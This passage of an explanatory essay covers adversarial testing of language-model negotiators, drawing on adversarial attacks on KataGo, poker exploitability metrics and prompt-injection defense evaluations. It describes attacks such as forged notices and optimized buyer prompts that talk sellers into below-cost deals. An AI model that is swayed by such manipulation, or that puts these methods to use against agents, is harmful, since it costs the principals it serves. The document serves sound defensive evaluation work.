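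The nine rounds also weakened the program in ordinary play. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Playing well and resisting attacks don't conflict in principle, since a perfect Go program would do both, but part of this program's training had consisted of strange games against a weak player. The rule against early passing weakened KataGo much less. KataGo with the rule won 46% of games against a copy without it.

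### Why training on one ring did not stop the next

Nearly all the new adversaries still won by capturing a ring. They varied its size, its position, and especially the shape of the small group of stones inside it. These differences don't matter to a human, because the defense is always to capture the inner group before the ring is captured. The hardened programs had seen many examples but hadn't learned this general defense. Similarly, a prompt rule drawn from transcripts may cover one forged notice but not the next.

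One adversary uses a different method, the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had treated as dead survives.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI's post about the work, explains why ordinary training would miss this. The rule against repetition almost never affects which move is right, and similar shapes come up in real games where they are harmless. The commenter also suggests that such programs have many blind spots, and that each adversary finds one or two by chance and exploits those without discovering the rest. If so, developers who block the attack a search has found still know little about how many others remain.

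Tseng and colleagues had expected robustness to be easy to achieve in Go, because the program is far better than people, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and self-play already trains the program against an opponent that plays to beat it. A language-model negotiator has none of these advantages. Its attacker can write anything, and its training may have rewarded helpfulness toward the people it now bargains with. The Go attackers did train for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days, and a company would probably notice a customer who tried to buy a million times. But the search in the H100 study needed far fewer tries, so this difference is not very reassuring.

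### Newer Go networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Compared with a purely convolutional network, this lowered the measured probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91% and raised the win rate against four KataGo networks from 53.6% to 60.9%.

The attack figures come from 24 games that Wang, Gleave and colleagues supplied, so they measure resistance to an attack developed against another program. The transformer program that Tseng and colleagues trained also did well against the original adversary, but an adversary trained specifically against it then won 78% of games.

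KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. These are improvements in ordinary play, and finding out whether the networks also resist attack requires testing them against an adversary trained to beat them.

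### What exploitability measures in poker

In some forms of poker, researchers can calculate a program's exploitability exactly instead of relying on a trained adversary. In larger forms, they can only calculate a lower bound.

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player game in which each player holds two private cards and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Before the cards are dealt, one player must put in a "big blind" and the other must put in half as much. Players may then bet any amount up to all their chips. The competition version has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to solve exactly.

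The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let $\sigma$ be a program's fixed strategy and $w(\sigma,o)$ the average amount per hand that an opponent $o$ wins from it. The program's exploitability is

$$E(\sigma)=\max_{o}\,w(\sigma,o)-v,$$

where $v$ is what the opponent would win if both sides played an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The players take turns posting the big blind, so neither has an advantage overall and $v$ is zero. A program with zero exploitability can't lose on average to anyone, although it may win less from weak players than a program that takes risks to exploit them.

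### The local best response method

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a way to look for large losses without finding a perfect opponent. Their attacker, local best response, never sees the program's cards, but it can look up how the program would act with any cards it might hold. It proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
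2. Each time the program acts, it updates these probabilities. If the program would raise with two aces and fold with a two and a seven, a raise makes the aces more likely.
3. For each bet it could make, it calculates how often the program would fold, and how often its own cards would win if the program stayed in.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected gain, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. If no action has a positive expected gain, it folds.

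Suppose the pot holds $P$ chips and the attacker has nothing to match. If it bets $a$, the program folds with probability $f$, and otherwise the attacker wins with probability $q$. The expected gain is

$$U(a)=fP+(1-f)\bigl[q(P+a)-(1-q)a\bigr].$$

When the pot holds 100 chips, the attacker's expected value from betting 100 is 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 55) = 61 chips if the opponent folds 40% of the time and the attacker wins 45% of the time when called. If the attacker would win 55% of the time without betting, checking is worth 55 chips, so it bets.

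The assumption in the last step is crude, because real players keep betting. But the attacker plays complete, legal hands, so its average winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability.

### Competition results and measured losses

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On this scale, a player that folds every hand loses 750, because it alternately forfeits a full and a half big blind. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the program Slumbot lost about 12 per hand to the winner, Baby Tartanian8. Act1, which came third, lost an average of about 17 per hand to the other two. Judged by these matches, all three programs were almost equally good.

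Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two earlier programs from the University of Alberta, both called Hyperborean. They varied which bets the attacker could make and in which rounds. In the table, "last two rounds" means that the attacker only checked or called before those rounds.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
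| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than 3,000 per hand to at least one version of the attacker, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Act1 had the smallest worst-case loss, 3,302 compared with Slumbot's 4,020, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. Lisý and Bowling could not test the competition's winner before their deadline, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy to save disk space.

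These results show how much Slumbot's strategy can lose to an opponent who knows it. They don't predict what a human would win, since no one at a poker table can look up the strategy for every hand. Competing programs built in similar ways may never exploit its weaknesses. All three of the top programs group similar hands and treat them alike, and Lisý and Bowling attribute much of the loss to this grouping.

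The table also shows that a weak attacker can give misleading results. An attacker that could use 56 bet sizes in all four rounds won less from the Hyperborean programs than they would have lost by folding. Its early bets made the programs fold before there was much in the pot, and forcing it to wait for the last two rounds raised its winnings about eightfold. A developer who ran only the first version would have thought both Hyperboreans were safer than Act1, when Act1 was the safest of the four programs.

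A fifth program, which did not group hands but considered only a few bet sizes, beat the attacker by 536 per hand when the attacker used the same few sizes. An exact calculation within that smaller game shows that the best opponent would have won 90 per hand. When the attacker could use 56 sizes, the attacker won 2,403 per hand. An attack can therefore fail because the attacker is limited, as Shi and colleagues suspected had happened in some of their tests on Gemini.

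Testing a program at several stages of its training, with a newly trained attacker each time, is more informative than testing it once. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze successive versions of Solly and trained new opponents against each. In a small three-player version of the game, these opponents won about 1.0 unit per round from an early Solly but only about 0.25 from versions with more training. The drop suggests that self-play made Solly harder to exploit, at least for opponents trained this way.

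### Where the comparison with bargaining fails

A 2026 workshop paper, *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, applies the same idea to language models. It uses auctions, markets and public-goods games whose equilibria are simple enough to calculate. It compares the models' results with those equilibria and with their results against rational and adversarial opponents. According to the abstract, the models concede too much, give way to pressure and extreme opening numbers, and often reach inefficient outcomes.

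Those findings fit the H100 study, but they cover several kinds of failure. When two agents miss a profitable deal, the outcome is inefficient, but neither has exploited the other. A negotiator may also protect itself by departing from equilibrium, which can't happen in poker.

In the ultimatum game from the H100 study, the opponent gains 39 against a target that accepts any share above its outside option of 30. If we treat this outcome as the equilibrium, a target that accepts 5 units has an exploitability of 65 − 39 = 26, because it lets the opponent gain 65. A target that refuses anything below 50 limits the opponent's gain to 20, so its exploitability is 20 − 39 = −19.

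In a two-player zero-sum game, the figure can't be negative, because no fixed strategy can keep its best opponent below the equilibrium value. The figure can be negative in bargaining because both sides lose the deal if one refuses, so an opponent that knows the target will refuse a low offer does better to offer more.

The figure also depends on which equilibrium the researcher picks. An even split is another equilibrium of the ultimatum game, if the target refuses anything less and the opponent knows it. Against that baseline, the target that accepts 5 has an exploitability of 45 instead of 26. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium gives the same value, so poker researchers don't have to choose. The need to choose an equilibrium is another reason to report the surplus itself in bargaining.

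The bargaining equivalent of always folding is refusing every deal. All six targets in the ultimatum game did worse than that against their optimized opponents, just as the poker programs lost more than they would have by always folding. A negotiator that always refuses can't be exploited, but it is also worthless to its principal. Any test of robustness in bargaining therefore has to count the good deals that a cautious negotiator turns down.

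Choosing the attacker's goal also takes more care in bargaining than in Go or poker. In those games, an attacker trained to win is also trained to make the program lose. In bargaining, an attacker trained only to reduce the seller's surplus may learn to refuse every reasonable price, which hurts the attacker too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage and presents a training method meant to prevent it while still finding weaknesses in other agents.

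Rewarding the attacker for its own profit, as the H100 study did, avoids the problem. When price is the only issue, the buyer's most profitable deal is also the seller's worst, but with several issues the two can differ, as in the 2019 study. A seller worried about ordinary customers should test against an attacker that maximizes its own profit. A seller with a rival that would pay to hurt it should also test against an attacker that maximizes its lead over the seller.

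## How to test and report a hardened negotiator

A negotiator's worst result against any opponent doesn't show how well it bargains. An opponent can refuse every deal, so every careful negotiator has the same worst result, which is earning nothing. This measure separates strong strategies from weak ones in poker, but for bargaining a developer has to choose a better measure before running any test.

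### Why the literal worst case is never above zero

Let $o_0$ be an opponent that rejects every offer and proposes nothing acceptable. No conversation with it ends in a deal, so every negotiator gets its outside option, which is zero. If the class $\mathcal{O}$ contains this opponent, then

$$W(\pi)=\min_{o\in\mathcal{O}}u(\pi,o)\;\le\;u(\pi,o_0)=0.$$

A negotiator that refuses every deal earns zero against everyone, so its worst-case surplus is zero, the highest possible. A seller that never accepts a price below cost gets the same score, whether it usually sells for 60 or 41. The literal worst case can identify sellers that accept losing deals, but it can't rank the rest. Removing $o_0$ from the class hardly helps, because a buyer who never pays more than 41 would still limit every seller with a cost of 40 to a surplus of at most 1.

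A tester can instead measure the negotiator's surplus against the opponent that earns the most for itself. Write $g(\pi,o)$ for the opponent's own expected surplus. The measure is

$$P(\pi)=u(\pi,o^{*}),\qquad o^{*}\in\arg\max_{o\in\mathcal{O}}g(\pi,o).$$

An opponent that refuses everything earns zero, so it drops out as soon as any other opponent can make a profit.

A report should give losses below the outside option separately. If $s$ is the negotiator's surplus over its outside option in a single conversation, its expected loss is the average of $\max(0,-s)$, which counts profitable deals as zero and other deals by how far they fall below zero. An opponent that refuses everything causes no loss, so the largest expected loss over a class of opponents is meaningful.

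Regret compares the negotiator with the best result that anyone could have got from the same opponent:

$$R(\pi,o)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',o)-u(\pi,o).$$

Regret is the gap between what a negotiator earned and what the best strategy would have earned against the same opponent. It is zero against an opponent that refuses everything, but large when the negotiator turns away an ordinary buyer. Zhang and colleagues measured regret against their simulated counterparts, and they stress that the strategy they compared the models with is optimal only for that simulator.

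Regret is informative only when measured over a list of opponents that the negotiator might plausibly meet, because every negotiator has high regret against some conceivable opponent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* with an opponent that accepts a deal only if it comes with the message this negotiator was least likely to send, and otherwise ends the talks. If there are 1,000 possible messages, the negotiator has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending that one. With a surplus of 40 at stake, it earns at most 0.04 on average, while a negotiator that knew which message to send would earn 40.

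The table compares four invented sellers, each with a cost of 40. The attacker values the item at 80. The ordinary buyer in the last column will pay up to 60 and uses no tricks.

| Seller | Literal worst case | Surplus against profit-maximizing attacker | Largest expected loss | Regret with ordinary buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Holds out for 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
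| Sells at 60, but attackers can talk it down to 42 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells at 60, but a forged notice gets it to accept 25 | −15 | −15 | 15 | 0 |

Surplus against a profit-maximizing attacker is the best single figure of the four, but a seller can score well on it just by being stubborn. A seller that refuses anything below 79 would earn 39 from such an attacker, because the attacker would learn that it can't get a lower price and would rather gain 1 than nothing. Only a test with honest buyers will reveal that the same seller would lose every customer who values the item at 70.

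### Four summaries of the same deals

How the developer summarizes the conversations can reverse the ranking of two sellers. Suppose sellers A and B each have 20 conversations with each of ten buyers. A earns 20 in every conversation with nine of the buyers. The tenth buyer uses a forged notice that works on A half the time, so A loses 30 in each of ten conversations and earns 20 in each of the other ten. The notice never works on B, but B bargains less well and makes small mistakes. With each buyer, B earns 16 in each of 18 conversations and loses 1 in each of the other two.

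| Measure | Seller A | Seller B | Better seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surplus | 17.5 | 14.3 | A |
| Average against the worst tested buyer | −5.0 | 14.3 | B |
| Average of the worst 5% of conversations | −30.0 | −1.0 | B |
| Share of conversations that end in a loss | 5% | 10% | A |

The loss rate favors A because it counts a loss of 30 the same as a loss of 1. The average of the worst 5%, which people in finance call expected shortfall, reflects the size of the losses. It needs a large sample, since the worst 5% of 20 conversations is one conversation.

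A's result against the worst tested buyer depends on how its losses are spread across buyers. If each buyer had caused one of A's ten losses, A's worst result against any buyer would have been 17.5, and A would have been ahead on three of the four measures with the same prices. But concentrated losses are more dangerous, because other buyers can copy the tenth buyer.

None of the four figures predicts what a newly optimized buyer would do to either seller. They can summarize either fixed or adaptive tests, so a report also has to specify which kind of opponent produced them. Bergemann and colleagues had every model bargain with every other in both roles, so they could see which opponents push others into deals worse than no deal. A single average per model would not have shown this.

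### The losing deals behind GPT-5.2's average

A reader can sometimes take a published average apart. In the ultimatum game that Wang and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2 averaged −13.10 over 20 conversations, while the optimized opponent averaged 39.10. The two surpluses add up to 40 in every deal and, if failed deals score zero, to nothing otherwise. The share $d$ of conversations that ended in a deal therefore satisfies

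$$40d=39.10-13.10=26,\qquad d=0.65.$$

GPT-5.2 made 13 deals in 20 conversations. It lost an average of 13.10 units per conversation, or 262 in total, which is about 20 per deal. Refusing was worth 30 units, so it accepted about 10 of the 100 units per deal on average.

Wang and colleagues report a 95% interval of 25.28 to 52.92 for the opponent's surplus, which supports this reading. Thirteen results near 60 and seven zeros would give an interval of almost exactly that width, so the 13 deals can't have differed much from one another, and every one must have been a loss.

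For each of the other five targets, the two averages add up to exactly 40, so every conversation ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 was the only target that sometimes avoided a deal, and this is the only reason its average was better than those of MiniMax-M2.5 (−17.85) and GLM-4.6 (−15.25). When it did agree, it lost more than either. The seven failed deals would give it little protection against an opponent that could try again. At the same success rate, that opponent would need about 1.5 conversations per deal, and GPT-5.2 would still lose about 20 per deal.

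Wang and colleagues report only the target's surplus after the hardening, so nobody can do the same calculation for the hardened GPT-5.2, which averaged 9.30. Either the opponent's average or the number of deals would have been enough.

### How many conversations a claim needs

If each deal has a probability $p$ of ending in a loss and the deals are independent, the chance of at least one loss in $n$ deals is

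$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of conversations when the buyer used one of their generated tactics. Over 200 such conversations, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The expected number of losses is one, but the chance of two or more is 26%. These calculations assume that each conversation is independent, so they will be wrong if buyers repeat what worked, because losses will then cluster.

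A negotiator that loses none of its $n$ test conversations may still have a loss rate above zero. The 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$.

| Conversations without a loss | Loss rate could still be | Chance of a loss in 200 deals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | almost 100% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
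| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

GPT-5 negotiated as the seller with an ordinary copy of itself 1,000 times without a loss, so a loss rate above 0.3% is unlikely with that buyer. But the rate was 0.5% with buyers who used the tactics. The limit in the table applies only to the opponents tested, and more conversations with the same buyer would not extend it to others.

A negotiator with a low loss rate can still lose every time to some tactics. If a tester tries each of 30,000 tactics once, a 0.5% loss rate means 150 losses. Repeating each of those 150 tactics ten times would show how many worked only by luck. The 1,500 new conversations should produce about eight losses if every tactic has the same 0.5% chance of working, but 1,500 if the 150 tactics always work.

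Luck also inflates the score of the prompt that wins a search. Suppose a search tries 48 equally good prompts, and the attacker's profit varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 30, about the same as in the GPT-5.2 result. With 20 conversations per prompt, the best of the 48 will seem about 15 units better than it is. The developer should therefore retest the winner and report only the new conversations. It helps to retest the top four or five prompts, in case bad luck lowered the best one's score, and then to test the winner of that round once more.

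Twenty conversations are too few to measure a modest improvement. With the same variation, the difference between a hardened and an undefended seller has a margin of error of about 19 units. Reducing that to 5 units takes about 280 conversations with each seller.

### The test, step by step

The developer first freezes the whole negotiator: the model version, the prompt, any filters or supervising agents, and the limits in the code that carries out its offers. If anyone edits a rule after seeing the attacks, the search for attacks has to start again. If the negotiator learns between deals, the developer freezes its learning method. Each attack is then a series of deals, because the attacker might accept poor terms early on to teach the negotiator a costly habit.

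The attacker then gets a description of the defense. For prompt rules, the program that writes new attacks and any human testers both get the full text. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies tell human testers about every defense in the system. The seller's cost is different, since a real buyer would have to guess it. Running the search once with the cost and once without it would show how much keeping it secret helps the seller.

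The next step is to run a new search for attacks against the frozen negotiator, scoring each by the attacker's profit. The search should start from several prompts, such as an ordinary buyer's prompt, the prompts that beat the undefended model and a few that people wrote after trying to break the defense by hand. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defense to spend time trying to break it themselves, because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. The old attackers are also worth running again, since they sometimes beat the new ones.

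Somebody also has to read the winning conversations. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. There is less room for this when a program computes the surplus from binding offers, but how a test handles broken conversations can still distort the result. Wang and colleagues excluded conversations in which an agent's output didn't correspond to a valid move, which makes sense in a study of bargaining. But a company would also want to know how often an opponent can make its negotiator produce invalid output, so a report should include the number of excluded conversations.

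The developer then keeps doubling the attack budget until the attacker's profit levels off. If the best buyer earns 22 after 50 candidates, 31 after 100, 36 after 200 and 36.5 after 400, more searching of the same kind will probably add little. The report should give the profit at every budget, so that readers can pick the budget they consider realistic.

A flat stretch can be misleading, however. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, a defense that relies on a secret key, the attacker scored poorly at first. Midway through training, it found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked. A developer who stopped early would have called the defense secure. A plateau is more convincing when several searches with different starting points or methods reach about the same profit.

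The undefended model needs a separate search for attacks, with the same budget and the same number of final conversations. Equal effort is hard to arrange with human attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The attackers' practice on the undefended version may explain part of the difference, as with Spotlighting in the same competition. A third comparison, between the hardened model and the undefended model with a simple price limit in code, would show whether hardening works better than the simplest alternative.

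Finally, the negotiator bargains with honest opponents before and after the hardening. Zhang and colleagues split a negotiator's surplus into two factors, the share of possible deals it closes and its average surplus in those deals. Suppose a seller closes 95% of possible deals at an average surplus of 20 before the hardening, and 80% at an average of 22 afterwards. Its surplus per deal has risen, but its surplus per conversation has fallen from 19.0 to 17.6. The deal rate alone isn't enough either, because the strongest models that Zhang and colleagues tested closed nearly every possible deal but still earned different amounts.

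Some of the honest opponents should have limits that rule out a deal, so that the test can count how often the negotiator agrees anyway. The test should also measure delay, since a suspicious negotiator may take longer to reach the same price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports what share of the possible surplus the two sides realize, both before and after subtracting the cost of delay. It treats deals that are worse than no deal as a separate question of reliability.

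A report could then make a claim like the following, which is invented. After a search through 400 candidates with full knowledge of the prompt rules, the best buyer held the hardened seller to an average surplus of 6 over 300 new conversations. An equal search against the undefended seller found a buyer that held it to −12. The hardened seller made no deal below cost in its 300 conversations, so its loss rate against that buyer is probably under 1%. Hardening lowered the seller's average surplus with honest buyers from 19.0 to 17.6.

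### Is this too cautious?

Liu, Wang and colleagues object to designing negotiators for the worst case. They argue that strategies meant to withstand any adversary can be far too conservative in games that combine competition with cooperation, and that a negotiator should learn about its opponent as it goes. Their proof with the password opponent supports part of this by showing that no single strategy is best against everyone. When they gave models seven different prompts, including a rational one, a begging one and an insulting one, no prompt did best against all the others.

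Their own method adapts during repeated bargaining. Before each move, the model lists five strategies and writes a message for each. A second model, which has read the earlier conversations, plays the opponent and simulates the rest of the talks. The negotiator sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward. In a game with a seller's cost of 43 and a buyer's budget of 63, the model earned more with this method than without it. It also did better than opponents that used other learning methods.

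The opponent in the password proof defeats bold negotiators as easily as cautious ones, so the proof isn't really an argument against caution. The opponent also gives up profitable deals whenever it receives the wrong message, which an attacker who wants money wouldn't do.

A company can also test for the worst case without designing only for it. Suppose an open seller earns 20 from honest buyers and −15 under attack, while a cautious one earns 15 and 10. If a share $q$ of the buyers are optimized attackers, the open seller averages $20-35q$ and the cautious one $15-5q$. The open seller does better when fewer than one buyer in six is an attacker. In a market with 1% attackers, caution would cost the company almost 5 per conversation. But the company needs adaptive tests to find the −15 and the 10 used in this comparison. It should also expect $q$ to rise if an attack pays well and buyers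 share it.

Negotiators that adapt need the same tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues used opponents that learned over repeated conversations, which are harder than a fixed script, but they did not optimize an opponent to beat the method. They prompt the simulated opponent to assume the best outcome for the negotiator when in doubt, and an attacker might be able to exploit that optimism.

The method's theoretical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In a game with few possible moves, this kind of learner will earn on average, over many rounds, about as much as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. The language-model version only approximates this. The comparison also assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves against any strategy. Suppose a buyer offers 42 in every round and a seller with a cost of 40 accepts. Given those offers, accepting was the best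 choice, so the seller has no regret, even though refusing for a week might have led the same buyer to pay 60.

### What a failed search is worth

Another objection is that adaptive tests can show that a defense fails but never that it is robust, because a search that finds no damaging buyer may have been too weak. Nasr and colleagues agree that experiments can't prove a defense robust, only fail to prove it broken, and write that a tester should try as hard as possible to break it.

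A failed search is evidence that the seller is robust, and that evidence is stronger the more often the search finds weaknesses that exist. A developer can estimate how often it does by planting weaknesses. For example, the developer might give ten copies of the seller a hidden habit, such as believing notices from a particular office, and run the search on each. Suppose the developer thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the hardened seller had a serious weakness. If the search finds nine of the ten planted weaknesses, a failure on the real seller lowers that probability to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If it finds only two, a failure lowers the probability to just 44%.

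These figures assume that the real weakness is as easy to find as the planted ones, which may not be true. KataGo's ring weakness went unnoticed for years and then turned out to be simple enough for a person to exploit. A developer can reasonably claim that the seller withstood a search with a stated budget that finds certain kinds of weakness. That claim is narrower than "robust", but a buyer would need a better or longer search to overturn it.

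### What a price floor guarantees

Sales below cost can be ruled out without searching for opponents that cause them. Suppose ordinary code checks every binding price and rejects anything below a floor $f$, which is at least the seller's cost $c$. Each conversation then ends either without a deal, for a surplus of 0, or with a deal at a price of at least $f$, for a surplus of at least $f-c$. Neither surplus is negative, so $u(\pi,o)\ge 0$ for every opponent $o$. The worst case is exactly 0, and no negotiator can guarantee more, because an opponent can always refuse to deal.

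This holds for every message anyone could write and for any attack budget, provided the code works, the cost is right and the price is the only thing the seller can give away.

With a floor of 40, seller A from the earlier example would no longer lose money to the forged notice. If its ten losing deals failed instead, its average would rise from 17.5 to 19.0, while B's would rise only from 14.3 to 14.4. B would still do better when each seller faces its worst buyer, by 14.4 to 10.0. The loss rate and the average of the worst 5% would be zero for both sellers, so the developer would have to compare them by how much each still earns above the floor when attacked.

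An attacker can still push the price down to the floor. Raising the floor to 50 would guarantee a gain of at least 10 per deal but lose every buyer whose limit is between 40 and 50. A floor can't replace good bargaining, though a more elaborate formula can replace some of it.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) takes the language model out of pricing. Its agent is a freight broker, who hires trucking companies and wants a low rate, so its limit is the most it will pay. A formula computes every offer from the round number and the broker's price targets, so a trucking company's arguments can't raise the offer. The model at most puts the offer into words. Against scripted trucking companies, the formula reached about the same savings and agreement rates as a language model that set its own prices.

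Those companies were fixed opponents, and a formula can be predictable. Suppose a broker starts at $2,000, aims to pay at most $2,150 and negotiates for ten rounds. With the setting that Nguyen and colleagues use for wide price ranges, it would offer about $2,027 in round five, $2,115 in round nine and $2,150 in round ten. A trucking company that has worked out the formula should refuse every offer until the last round. The broker would never offer more than its target, but it might end up paying the target every time.

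A floor also has to allow for money the seller loses after agreeing on a price, as Anthropic's shop did through refunds. *LLM eBay* (2026) proposes a marketplace for fine-tuned language models in which a verification score raises or lowers what the seller receives. The score is noisy, so the design protects unlucky sellers by capping the deduction at 12% of the posted price in its standard setting. A seller with a cost of 40 then avoids a loss by listing at 40 / 0.88 (about 45.50) or more, and the marketplace can enforce that minimum in code. With a floor of 40, the seller could agree to a price of 42 and receive less than 37.
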